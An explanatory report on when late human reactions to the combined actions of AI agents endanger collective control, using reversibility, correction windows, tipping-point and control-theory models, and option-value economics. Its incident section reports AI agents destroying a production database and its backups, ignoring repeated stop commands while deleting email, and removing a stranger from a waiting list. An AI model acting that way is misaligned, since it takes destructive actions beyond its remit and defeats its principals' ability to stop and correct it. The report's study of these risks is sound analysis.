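# When late reactions to AI matter: reversibility and the speed of human response

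## What it means to react late and to undo an outcome

The worry that machines might act too quickly for people to correct them is older than modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is over. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine had better be quite sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

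AI agents are programs that take actions, such as buying goods or changing files, toward a goal someone has set for them. The people or bodies they act for are their *principals*, including users, firms, voters and governments. When many agents act at once, their combined actions can change a market or an institution in a way that no single principal chose. Such changes are called *aggregate dynamics*, and they can happen before the principals notice anything. People disagree about how much that matters. One view is that it matters mainly where the effects are permanent or become entrenched, and that people can fix other effects late.

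Wiener's phrase joins two conditions, speed and irrevocability, that can occur separately. A program that misfiles ten thousand documents in a second acts fast, but the damage is easy to undo if someone kept the old index. A process can also be slow and ruinous, as in one of Wiener's own examples. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. The machine doesn't have to be fast for this to happen. Every bottle is harmless, and he could have switched the line off at any time had he known that nobody was buying. Wiener's general point was that trouble arises whenever two controllers with very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

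### One pricing error with two endings

An invented case shows the difference. A valley town has 4,000 households and one heating-oil dealer. Every household has an AI agent that orders its oil, and all the agents read the same online price list. One October, the list overstates the dealer's price by ten per cent.

In the first version, the agents pay the higher price, and the households together lose 8,000 euros a week. Nobody notices the error until the dealer does its accounts four weeks later. The dealer refunds the 32,000 euros the following month. If the error had gone unnoticed for eight weeks, the loss would have been 64,000 euros, and the dealer could still have refunded it.

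In the second version, the agents respond sensibly to a high price and move their orders to a warehouse 200 kilometres away. The dealer has no income to service its loan, so it goes bankrupt and sells its lorries. Somebody then corrects the list in a minute, but this doesn't reverse the bankruptcy.

Any household could have told its agent to keep buying locally, and the agent would have obeyed, but the dealer would have kept only one customer out of 4,000. *Collective control* is the ability of principals together to change the overall outcome, and the town can lack it even when every agent obeys its household. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, describe a similar gap within a single system of many agents, where each agent passes its own permission check but together they produce an effect that their supervisor has prohibited. On the scale of whole societies, Kulveit,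 Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent a gradual and effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

### Where the time goes

*Reaction time* is the total time principals need to detect a problem, decide what to do and carry it out. Suppose the oil dealer can survive 35 days without orders. The town takes 18 days to notice the problem, another 24 to agree on a remedy because its council meets once a month, and one more to have the list corrected and the orders restored. That makes 43 days, eight too many. Speeding up the last step can't save the dealer, since it takes only a day. An alert on day three about the collapse in local orders could, because it would cut the total to 28 days. A single household spends little time deciding, which is one reason individual reaction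 times are a poor guide to a town's.

Wiener used the example of ataxia to distinguish lack of information from lack of power. A patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, people may have the power to change a machine's course but not know until too late that they should use it. People who do know may still act too late. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carrying water and cannot stop it. He understands that he is in trouble, but Wiener remarks that if he had to search his master's books for the counter-spell, he might drown before he found it.

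Reported failures of AI agents fall into similar groups. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 reported incidents by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it, with some incidents counted in more than one category. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, the failure was visible but left no meaningful chance to stop it. For example, one coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In 42 incidents, people tried to stop the agent or take over, and failed. In a separate category, also with 42 incidents, those affected could not undo the action or get it put right.

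The counts include only cases that reached two public databases, so they do not measure how common each failure is. They also concern people's dealings with particular agents and barely cover the combined effect of many. Still, they give a reason to distinguish how long it takes to react from whether the outcome can be undone. One woman repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone to an agent that was deleting her email, but it kept going. She eventually stopped it by killing the process on her computer, but more than 200 messages were permanently lost.

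### What a late correction can achieve

The *correction window* is the time during which a correction, once begun, would still restore the outcome. The window may be unlimited, but if it ends, its end is the *point of no return*. A correction counts as begun when it takes effect, so all of the reaction time has to fit inside the window. For the overcharged households, the window stays open as long as the dealer keeps its books and remains solvent. For the dealer without customers, the window lasts 35 days.

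A correction that comes late can end in one of four ways:

- It restores the old state. An outcome is *reversible* if principals can bring it back to the earlier state, or to one they accept as equivalent, at a bearable cost. The refund is an example, more or less. Exact restoration asks for a good deal more. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, who classify single actions by AI agents, require a full record of the prior state, the ability to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change.
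- It compensates for the harm. An outcome is *compensable* if nobody can undo it but a later action can offset it, such as a payment or a correction notice. The town might pay the dealer's former drivers. The line between refund and compensation is thin: a household that turned the heating down to afford the bill gets its money back and has still spent a cold month.
- It changes only the future course. The town corrects the list, the next dealer is safe from that error, and the old one stays bankrupt. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, give a physical case. Ice sheets may already be bound to raise the sea by around 10 metres, but the melting could take 10,000 years at 1.5 °C of warming and less than 1,000 above 2 °C, so people still have a say in the pace.
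- It changes nothing. When Microsoft's Copilot falsely presented a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, the removal of the claim lasted three days, as Wang and colleagues recount.

Authors use "reversible" in different senses, which can cause confusion. Han and Boyle call a system of agents reversible if an authorised supervisor can withdraw one of its collective capabilities, keep it withdrawn while the agents adapt, and later re-establish useful cooperation. They acknowledge that physical consequences may persist. In this report's terms, the supervisor has power over the future course but may not restore anything.

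An effect is *self-entrenching* if it becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts. The bankruptcy is partly self-entrenching. In the first weeks, a buyer could take over the tanks, the lorries and the customer list. A year later, the depot is a block of flats, the drivers have moved away, and the warehouse has expanded because of the valley's orders. Self-entrenchment can close a correction window, though a loan deadline can close one just as firmly. Some outcomes, such as an agent's publication of a secret, have no correction window at all.

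### Degree, cost and whose loss

In international law, Article 35 of the UN International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility requires a state that has committed a wrongful act to re-establish the situation that existed before. This is required only to the extent that it is not "materially impossible" and the burden is not out of all proportion to the benefit. When restoration is unavailable, compensation becomes more important.

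Reversibility in this model is a matter of degree and depends on what the town can afford. With enough public money, the town could set up an oil dealer again, perhaps with the same drivers. The bankruptcy would be more reversible for a richer town in the same position.

Undoing an action can also cause damage. In a small database experiment, Waghmare and Sufi found that removing a table an agent had created can erase a row someone else added later, even though the database then looks the same as it did before the agent acted. In the valley, sending every order back to a revived local dealer might cost the warehouse's new drivers their jobs. The older an error is, the more other people may have built on it. This is a mild form of self-entrenchment, and it probably affects many late corrections that look unlimited in theory.

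The total loss also depends on whose losses are counted. The households may be content with the warehouse and see nothing to reverse, but the dealer has lost a business, and a pensioner who never had an agent and ordered by telephone has lost a supplier. Wang and colleagues note that the person who delegates, the person harmed and the person who has to repair the harm are often different people. In one of their incidents, an agent testing a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the place. Han and Boyle meet the same difficulty when they set a maximum for risk and a minimum for service. They point out that whoever chooses those numbers decides whose risk and whose service count.

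### The claim under examination

In these terms the claim is that when aggregate dynamics outrun principals' reaction time, this endangers collective control mainly where the effects are irreversible or self-entrenching. It rests on two conditionals:

- If the correction window is unlimited, delay raises the cost of an error but does not end control.
- If the correction window is limited, principals have control only if their reaction time is shorter than the window.

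Lenton and colleagues published nearly the same condition for the climate. They multiply risk, which is the probability *p* of a bad outcome times its damage *D*, by urgency, which is the reaction time τ divided by the time *T* left to intervene:

E = p × D × τ / T

*E* stands for how much of an emergency the situation is. They write that "we have lost control" if τ / T is greater than 1, meaning that the reaction time (τ) is longer than the time left to intervene (T). They estimate that the reaction time for reaching net zero emissions is 30 years at best, and think the time left to prevent tipping could already have shrunk towards zero.

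As *T* grows without limit, the ratio and the emergency both go to zero, which is roughly what the claim implies for an unlimited window. But the formula leaves out losses that accumulate during the delay, because *D* is the damage from one bad outcome, while the overcharged households lose another 8,000 euros every week. A long delay can therefore be very expensive even with an unlimited window. This is compatible with the claim, which is only that the expense does not amount to a loss of control.

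Whether people have lost control also depends on which outcome is meant. Lenton and colleagues think people may have lost control of whether tipping happens but still have some control over how fast the damage builds up. The town no longer controls whether its old dealer survives, but it can still decide whether there will be a dealer next winter. People who disagree about whether a case is a loss of control may simply have different outcomes in mind. When people can only compensate for a harm, they have, strictly speaking, lost control of the outcome, even if a fair payment leaves nobody with a complaint.

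When there is no longer time to undo an outcome, or never was, prevention is the only protection. Wiener gave this advice for machines that are both fast and irrevocable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports the same result from a model of a single agent, in which neither catching bad actions nor being able to undo them can substitute for removing the opportunity for them, as far as the irreversible part of the harm is concerned.

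There are four competing views of the claim. The closest to it is that delay matters only where effects reinforce themselves, because only there does waiting make them impossible to remedy. A more relaxed view is that people can correct most mistakes with a technology after they have adopted it. Others object that speed removes control even when people can undo each step, since new changes keep arriving while they are still dealing with the old ones. The fourth view concerns people's means of correction. Principals have *leverage*, meaning labour, taxes, votes, purchases and legal force that they can withhold or impose to make others act. If AI systems make these ineffective, people may have no means left to regain their leverage.

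## The view that delay matters only where effects feed on themselves

Reacting late usually does some harm, but on the narrowest of the four views, it makes people lose control only when the problem produces more of itself. Such a problem grows while people deliberate, and at some point it grows faster than they can repair it. Without this kind of feedback, people who could correct an error today can still correct it next year, though with greater losses. A small model makes the argument exact and shows its assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

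### A race between growth and repair

In a hypothetical example, thousands of AI agents consult and add to a public register of suppliers that starts with 1,000 wrong entries. A repair team can fix 5,000 entries a month, but it starts late because somebody first has to notice the problem and agree to pay for the work. Let *x* be the number of wrong entries in thousands, *x0* its starting value (here 1) and *U* the most that the team can fix in a month, also in thousands (here 5). How much the delay matters depends on how *x* changes before the repairs start.

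The errors may fade, perhaps because agents routinely replace old entries with fresh ones. If the number of wrong entries halves every four months, the total harm has a limit. If we count each wrong entry once for every month it survives, the total is about 5,800 even if the team never starts.

Errors may also pile up at a steady pace. Suppose a faulty scanner adds 1,000 wrong entries every month. After two years there are 25,000. If the team removes 5,000 a month while the scanner keeps adding 1,000, the job takes a little over six months. After ten years there are 121,000, and the job takes two and a half years. The team eventually succeeds with any *U* above the monthly inflow. If *U* is below the inflow, the team fails, but it would have failed even if it had started on the first day. The overcharges to households in the valley built up at a steady pace, which is why a late refund still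 worked.

Finally, the errors may compound. Agents copy entries from one another, so each wrong entry gives rise to others, and the number doubles every four months. The growth rate *a* is then ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173 per month, and the register gains *a* × *x* thousand new errors a month. Once the team is at work,

dx/dt = a x − U

The number of errors falls only while *U* is greater than *a x*. If *U* is smaller, *x* rises, *a x* rises with it, and the team falls further behind every month. The dividing line is at x = U/a, which is about 28,900 wrong entries. Before anybody intervenes, x = x0 e^(a t). Setting this equal to U/a and solving for the time gives the last useful moment:

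T = ln(U / (a x0)) / a

With these numbers, *T* is about 19.4 months, which is the length of the correction window.

| Repairs start in month | Wrong entries by then | Months until the register is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4,000 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 8,000 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 16,000 | 4.7 |
| 19 | 26,900 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 32,000 | never |

The register itself doesn't change dramatically between months 19 and 20. But the time repairs would take rises steeply just before the window closes, which gives some warning to anyone tracking it.

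Either doubling the team or starting with half as many errors adds four months to the window, exactly one doubling time. Halving the growth rate does far more, extending the window to about 46.8 months. To gain as much by repair alone, the team would have to work more than a hundred times faster, because *U* appears only inside the logarithm, while *a* also divides the whole expression. For the register, a rule that stops agents from copying an entry until it is a few months old would probably be more worthwhile than hiring more staff.

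The model's obvious weakness is that it assumes doubling continues, when a register can run out of clean entries. If the register holds *K* thousand entries, errors spread at the rate a x (1 − x/K), because a copied error adds to the total only when it lands on a clean entry. This rate peaks at a K/4, when half the register is wrong. A register of 100,000 entries therefore never gains more than about 4,300 errors a month, and a team that fixes 5,000 a month can clear the backlog whenever it starts. A last useful moment exists only if *K* is greater than 4U/a, about 115,000 entries. Knowing that a problem doubles every four months is therefore not enough to establish a deadline, because the deadline also depends on how large the problem can get compared with the capacity to repair it.

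### When the means of correction shrink

So far, *U* has stayed constant while people hesitated. It may not, for instance if workers lose the power to strike because firms no longer need them. Suppose the repair team loses half its capacity every eight months. Its capacity at time *t* is then U e^(−b t), with *b* equal to ln 2 / 8, or about 0.087 per month, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = a x − U e^(−b t)

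Consider a correction that only just holds its own. The number of errors has to shrink at the same rate as the team, so dx/dt must equal −b x. Putting this into the equation gives x = U e^(−b t) / (a + b). If *x* is above this line when the correction begins, the errors escape, and if it is below, they go to zero. Before the correction, *x* is still x0 e^(a t), so the last useful moment is

T = ln(U / ((a + b) x0)) / (a + b)

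This comes to about 11.4 months, compared with 19.4 for a team of constant size. An institution that takes 15 months to react would have been in time with the constant team but is now too late, even though the errors spread no faster. Doubling the team at the start now adds only 2.7 months.

A correction can also look successful when it is already too late. In month 12, there are 8,000 wrong entries. The team can still fix about 1,770 a month, and only about 1,390 new errors appear, so the total falls to about 7,200 over the next four months. A review after the first three months would conclude that the repair was working. But by the end of the fourth month, the team is too small to keep up with new errors, and the total rises from then on.

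Shrinking leverage is a problem for the view itself. The faulty scanner adds a steady 1,000 errors a month, and after about 18.6 months the team's capacity falls below that inflow. From then on the team can't keep up, no matter when it began, even though the errors don't feed on themselves. The valley's oil dealer is another such case. Its cash fell by a similar amount each day until it missed a loan payment. A defender of the view could stretch "feeding on itself" to cover leverage that erodes during the delay, which seems fair, since waiting then makes correction harder. The missed loan payment is harder to fit under that definition, so the word "only" is probably too strong.

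### How much delay an unstable system tolerates

The register involves a single late decision. Most control is continuous, though: people watch, adjust and watch again, and always act on figures that are somewhat out of date. Control engineers describe this with the *delay margin*, the longest delay at which a given control rule still keeps a system stable. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, restate a result by Middleton and colleagues for systems with exactly one self-amplifying component that grows steadily at a rate *a*. The largest delay margin that any rule can achieve is

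2 / a

For errors that double every four months, the limit is about 11.5 months, or slightly less than three doubling times. The result has conditions:

- The system and the rule are both linear, and neither changes over time.
- A single rule has to work for every delay from zero up to the limit. A rule tailored to one exactly known delay falls outside the result, but institutions rarely know their own delays exactly.
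- The rule may push as hard as it needs to.

The limit is lower if a correction initially pushes the wrong way, as when a recall of faulty goods first causes a shortage. Engineers represent this with a second rate, *z*, and the limit becomes 2/a − 2/z as long as *z* is greater than *a*. In an example in both Ringh and colleagues and *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019), *a* is 0.1081 and *z* is 10, so the limit drops only from 18.5 to 18.3. With the register's growth rate and a *z* of 0.5 per month, it would drop from 11.5 months to 7.5.

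Ringh and colleagues note that a system that is already stable can tolerate an infinite delay, since doing nothing keeps it stable. This supports the view, but it shows only that some safe response exists, and people may choose a different one. Suppose a quantity stays wherever it is put, and a rule corrects it at a monthly rate of *k* times the error reported τ months earlier. The quantity settles only if k × τ is less than π/2, about 1.57. If *k* is 0.5 and the figures are four months old, the product is 2, and the corrections produce larger and larger swings. The error would not have grown on its own, and the feedback came entirely from people reacting strongly to old figures.

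Real corrections also have limited force. *Parametrization of completeness in symbolic abstraction of bounded input linear systems* (2014) includes a proof that if a linear system diverges in every direction, no bounded input can return it to rest from every starting point. At best, a bounded input can return it from starting points close to rest. In the register, that means starting with fewer than 28,900 errors.

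Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, discussed limits of this sort that no design can remove. The printed version (Stein, 2003) illustrates them with a broomstick balanced on a hand. A stick falls faster the further it leans, and a short stick falls faster than a long one. Stein assumes that a person can respond usefully to movements of up to about two cycles per second, and calculates that balancing becomes much harder once the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half, even though the person reacts as quickly as before. For a stick of that length, the lean doubles roughly every 0.15 seconds. Stein also discusses more serious cases, including the Chernobyl reactor and a prototype of the Gripen fighter that crashed on landing in 1989, and says that part of the responsibility for both can be traced to control systems.

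### Crossing a threshold and coming back

Many systems absorb pressure for a long time and then give way. A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which internal feedback carries a system into a different state. This change takes time, so a system that has crossed the threshold may still go back if the pressure drops quickly enough.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how quickly. They studied the most common mathematical type of tipping point, a fold, where a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. If *R* is the furthest that the pressure exceeds the threshold and *t* is the time it spends above, the system recovers when

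d R t² ≤ 16

The constant *d* is a property of the system. It is the square of the rate at which the system recovers from small disturbances, divided by the remaining distance to the threshold, both measured just short of the threshold. Under the law, a system can tolerate four times the exceedance if the overshoot lasts half as long. The law is an approximation that requires the pressure to change slowly compared with the system's own motion, the overshoot to be small, and the pressure to rise and fall roughly along a parabola.

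Ritchie and colleagues use a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon as their example. Land warms faster than the ocean, and this difference draws in moist wind. The moisture falls as rain and releases heat, which strengthens the wind. If haze or changes in land cover reflect more sunlight, the land warms less and this loop weakens. The model's present-day reflectivity (the fraction of sunlight reflected) is 0.47, and the threshold is about 0.53. In four scenarios, reflectivity rises past the threshold and then returns to 0.47. In this model *d* is 318.36 per decade squared, so *t* must be in decades.

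| Peak above the threshold (R) | Years above the threshold | d R t² | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 2.0 | The monsoon recovers |
| 0.02 | 11 | 7.7 | The monsoon recovers |
| about 0.027 | 12.7 | 13.9 | Balanced on the boundary |
| 0.03 | 13.3 | 16.9 | The monsoon shuts down |

Only the overshoot of 0.03 tips the monsoon. It differs from the balanced case by 0.003 in reflectivity and about seven months. The balanced case should have a product of 16, but the rounded figures give roughly 14, which shows fairly well how approximate the law is at this size. Ritchie and colleagues present the figures as an illustration and warn against using them to set policy.

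Reflectivity returned to its old value in all four scenarios, including the one in which the monsoon failed. People can therefore remove a cause completely without undoing its effect, as when the valley town corrected its price list after the dealer had gone bankrupt. But late correction can also work, since the monsoon recovered in two scenarios that had spent around a decade past the threshold.

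Large overshoots must be reversed sooner than the inverse-square law implies. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (Enache, Kozak and colleagues, 2024) compares the height of an overshoot with the system's usual safety margin, which is how far below the threshold the pressure normally sits. The law holds roughly as long as the overshoot is smaller than this margin. For larger overshoots, the permitted time falls faster, and if the overshoot begins and ends at definite times, it eventually falls in proportion to 1/R rather than 1/√R. For an abrupt overshoot five times the margin, the permitted time is less than half what the law implies. The paper concludes that overshoots are "less safe than previously thought", especially high and fast ones. If AI agents push a market or an institution past a threshold, the overshoot may well be high and fast, so the law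 would overestimate the time available to reverse it in the cases that worry people most.

### When one system pushes another

The pressure on a system often comes from another system that is itself changing. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, extended the law to pairs in which a slow system influences a fast one and the fast one has no influence in return. As the slow system tips, it can push the fast one over its threshold for a while. In simplified notation, with *P* for the peak of the push, *Pc* for the fast system's threshold and *C* for how sharply the push bends back at its peak, the overshoot is safe when

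F (P − Pc) / √C < 1

*F* depends on how the fast system recovers from small disturbances and equals the square root of d/2. A sharp, brief peak has a large *C* and is safer than a broad one of the same height.

The danger depends on how the two systems are connected. If the push on the fast system depends on the slow system's state, making the slow system slower does not help much, because the strength of connection at which the fast system tips settles at a constant. If the push depends on how quickly the slow system changes, as with meltwater from an ice sheet, slower change lets the fast system withstand a stronger connection, without any upper limit.

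Sinet and colleagues tested their criterion on two simple climate models. In one, the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, collapses and reduces rainfall over the Amazon. The circulation briefly dips below its final, collapsed level before settling, and this dip can push the forest over its threshold. They considered strengths from 0 to 0.88 for the connection between the circulation and the forest. Below about 0.55, the forest never crosses its threshold. Overshoots are safe only in a narrow band above that, and in their example 0.57 is safe but 0.62 is not.

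In the other model, the melting Greenland ice sheet adds fresh water to the Atlantic. If the ice sheet takes longer than about 2,355 years to collapse, the Atlantic circulation stays below its tipping threshold. If the collapse takes between about 1,810 and 2,355 years, the circulation crosses the threshold but recovers. If the collapse is faster than that, the circulation tips. Current estimates put the system in the range where the circulation never crosses the threshold.

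Both models are conceptual and leave out random disturbances and any influence of the fast system on the slow one. The criterion also overestimates the safe region in the Amazon model, where the dip is too lopsided for a parabola. The Greenland result is probably the more interesting one for the question of late reactions, because the same amount of ice melts in every case and what happens to the circulation depends on how fast it melts. People who can't prevent a change may still protect the systems it affects by slowing it.

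### Slower recovery as a warning

To use the inverse-square law, one needs *d*, and nobody can push a monsoon over its threshold to find out. Ritchie and colleagues describe a way to estimate it from ordinary fluctuations. Small shocks constantly knock a system away from its normal state, and near a threshold it returns more slowly. Successive readings therefore become more alike. If *r* is the correlation between one reading and the next (the autocorrelation) and the readings are one time unit apart, the recovery rate is about 1 − r, and

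d ≈ (1 − r)² / (distance to the threshold)

In an invented system with monthly readings, an *r* of 0.8 and a threshold two units away, *d* is about 0.02 and the system can exceed its threshold by one unit for up to 28 months. If *r* were 0.9 and the threshold just as far away, *d* would be about 0.005 and the limit 57 months. The limit is longer because a sluggish system takes longer to tip. Slow recovery is usually treated as a bad sign because it can mean that a threshold is close, but it can also mean that the system is sluggish by nature.

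A second measurement at a different level of pressure can distinguish these cases. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly as pressure rises, reaching zero at the threshold. If the recovery rate drops from 0.2 to 0.14 after pressure rises by one unit, its square falls from 0.04 to about 0.02, so the threshold is about one more unit away. Slower recovery raises autocorrelation, so researchers have looked for that rise in climate records and lake sediments.

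The method has several ways to fail:

- There may be too little data. Three years of monthly readings give *r* with a standard error of about 0.1 when its true value is 0.8. That is too coarse to distinguish 0.8 from 0.9 reliably, and the permitted times for those values differ by a factor of two. Halving the error takes twelve years of readings.
- The pressure may change too fast. The estimate assumes a system that fluctuates around a nearly constant state. If the pressure moves substantially between readings, the fluctuations have no time to show how the system recovers.
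- Chance may tip the system early. Ritchie and colleagues show that random shocks can tip it even if the pressure never reaches the threshold, and that this becomes more likely the longer it lingers nearby.
- There may be no slowing to observe. No small shock would have revealed the date of the oil dealer's loan payment. The errors in the register compound from the first day, so there is no stable state for them to return to.

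Early warnings are therefore most useful for systems that change slowly and have long records. Fast collective behavior among AI agents is close to the opposite, although agents' activity tends to be recorded frequently.

### What the model shows without measurements

The main objection is that nobody has measured *a*, *U* or *d* for a labour market, an electorate or a society that relies on AI agents, and it's not clear what the units would be. Wrong entries in a register are easy to count, but "loss of collective control" isn't one quantity, and different parts of it may grow at different rates. *U* is perhaps the least convincing of the three, because people's effort isn't fixed. A visible crisis brings in money, staff and new laws. If the capacity to correct grows in proportion to the problem, and at a higher rate than *a*, the window never closes. The law for tipping points also requires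 a threshold of a particular mathematical type. A critic can reasonably say that the figure of 19.4 months, though precise, applies only to a hypothetical register.

The model is more useful for showing which uncertainties matter. If the guess for *U* is wrong by a factor of two, the last useful moment moves by four months in either direction, but the same error in *a* could put it anywhere from 7.7 to 46.8 months. People with limited resources for measurement should therefore devote most of them to how fast the problem grows, and relatively few to how strong their remedies are.

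They should also start early, because steady and compounding growth look much the same at first. Errors that compound and double every four months go from 1,000 to 2,000 in the first four. A scanner that starts at 1,000 errors and adds 250 a month also reaches 2,000 by then, and the two totals never differ by more than about 90 along the way. By month 12 the difference is clear, with 8,000 errors from compounding and 4,000 from the scanner, but 12 of the 19.4 months in the correction window have passed. Someone who waits for proof that a problem feeds on itself may therefore use up most of that window.

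Institutions rarely know how fast a new problem will grow, but they often have a fair idea of how long they take to react, and from that they can estimate the fastest growth they could handle. With the register's numbers, a body that needs two years to react can cope with errors that double every 4.7 months or more slowly. If its repair team were twice as large, the figure would be 4.1 months. Because this limit barely depends on *U*, a parliament that needs two years to pass a law could say roughly which problems are too fast for it without knowing much about how strong the law would be.

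## The view that most mistakes can be corrected after adoption

A parliament can compare its own speed with the growth of a problem only if it knows which problem to watch, and with a new technology it usually doesn't. People who hold the more relaxed view see this as a reason to adopt the technology, find out what goes wrong and then correct it. They accept that many corrections will come late, but they think that waiting for certainty about the harms is usually worse, provided that correction remains practical.

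### Collingridge's dilemma

The view owes much to the British scholar David Collingridge and his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote its central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

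The obvious response is to ask for better forecasts. Collingridge expected people to go on being wrong about the future, and thought they should choose technologies that stay easy to correct. Genus and Stirling describe what he looked for:

- Insensitivity to error. People can discover and remedy a mistake quickly, and the mistake costs little more than the right decision would have.
- A low *control cost*, which is the cost of applying the remedy. If nobody can estimate this beforehand, the option with lower fixed costs is safer, because abandoning it wastes less money.
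- Alternatives. It is easier to change course with many small units than with a few large plants, although society gives up some economies of scale.

He also listed long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology. His cases included nuclear power, high-rise system building, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

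Collingridge's advice is stricter than "adopt now, fix later", since he wanted people to avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. In the valley with one oil dealer, his advice might have led the town to make its agents split their orders between two suppliers. The households would have paid slightly more for oil, but they could still have reversed the change.

Regulators have done better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article about some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, attributes many of the successes to the fact that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still emits exhaust, which chemists understand. Supporters of regulation often failed in their first attempt or two, and millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up, but regulation did catch up. In nuclear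 power and civil aviation, by contrast, the dangers were so widely recognised that engineers built in several layers of protection early on.

However, the article counts control that lags and then catches up as a success only if nature does not collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. The historical record therefore supports late correction mostly for harms that left enough time for it.

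### What an open option is worth

Economists have a way to measure the value of waiting. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, studied irreversible decisions such as building on wild land. If the land's future value is uncertain and people will learn more about it, leaving the land alone has additional value because they can still act on what they learn. Environmental economists call this *quasi-option value*.

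Suppose a city is considering AI agents to buy its supplies. In the first year, they would save 10 million euros. In the second, they would save another 10 million with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4, suppliers would learn to exploit them and the city would lose 30 million, spread evenly over the year. Reliable news about which of these will happen arrives at the start of the second year. Ignoring interest, the expected values in millions are:

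- If the city waits for the news, it adopts only if the news is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.
- If it adopts irreversibly, perhaps because it dismisses its purchasing staff, the value is 10 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = 4.
- If it adopts and can withdraw the moment bad news arrives, the value is 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16.

A city that ignored the coming news would adopt, because irreversible adoption is worth 4 and never adopting is worth 0. The prospect of news makes waiting the better choice. The quasi-option value is 2 here, because the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, measures it as the improvement from waiting over the best choice without waiting.

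Real withdrawal takes time. If the city withdraws after a fraction *f* of the second year, it suffers that fraction of the loss, and adoption is worth

16 − 12f

This stays above 6 until *f* reaches about 0.83, so the city can react ten months late and still do better than if it had waited. Waiting is certain to cost the city 10 million, while a whole year without reacting has an expected cost of 12 million.

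The ten-month limit depends heavily on the numbers. If the possible loss is 300 million instead of 30 million, the city has only one month to withdraw. If the loss is 30 million but withdrawal itself costs 15 million, it has four. The city may also lose the ability to withdraw. Suppose the last of the old purchasing staff leave after six months, and correction is no longer useful after that. Adoption is still worth 11 million if the city withdraws after five months, but only 4 million if it needs seven, in which case it should have waited to adopt.

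In the example so far, the city learns about the agents whether or not it adopts them. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that the option to postpone has value only because people learn by waiting. But the city might discover how suppliers exploit the agents only by using them. It would then know no more after a year of waiting than before. Adopting only in the second year would have an expected value of −6, so the city would never adopt.

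| Choice | News arrives anyway | Harm shows only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a year | 6 | 0 |
| Adopt with no way back | 4 | 4 |
| Adopt, withdraw six months into the second year | 10 | 10 |
| Adopt, withdraw at once on bad news | 16 | 16 |

When harm shows only in use, even irreversible adoption is better than waiting. This is probably the strongest argument for acting first.

Few studies have measured how much the chance to learn is worth in practice, and two that the OECD chapter cites differ on how large that value is. Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that the chance to learn justified preserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, and found that they valued the chance to learn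 for another year at more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement.

Irreversibility does not always justify holding back, either. Results in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggest that it does so in more cases than economists had recognised, but that the rule fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

### Learning by use, by waiting or by both

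Economists who model AI adoption reach quite different conclusions about its best speed, mainly because they make different assumptions about learning and withdrawal. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*. With probability *μ*, AI is harmful and each unit also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), so the planner learns nothing without adopting some AI.

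Suppose the planner can reverse adoption. Without any learning, adoption makes sense only if *μ* is below b/d. With learning, the payoffs in the model justify full adoption as long as

μ < (1 + δ) b / (d + δ b)

where *δ* is the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its payoffs.) With *b* at 10, *d* at 40 and equal weight on both periods, the limit rises from 25 to 40 per cent. Between those figures, the planner expects AI to do more harm than good and should still adopt it fully for one period to find out. The city had the same 40 per cent risk, but its harm could begin only in the second year. In Gans's model, harm can begin on the first day, so at 40 per cent the planner only breaks even.

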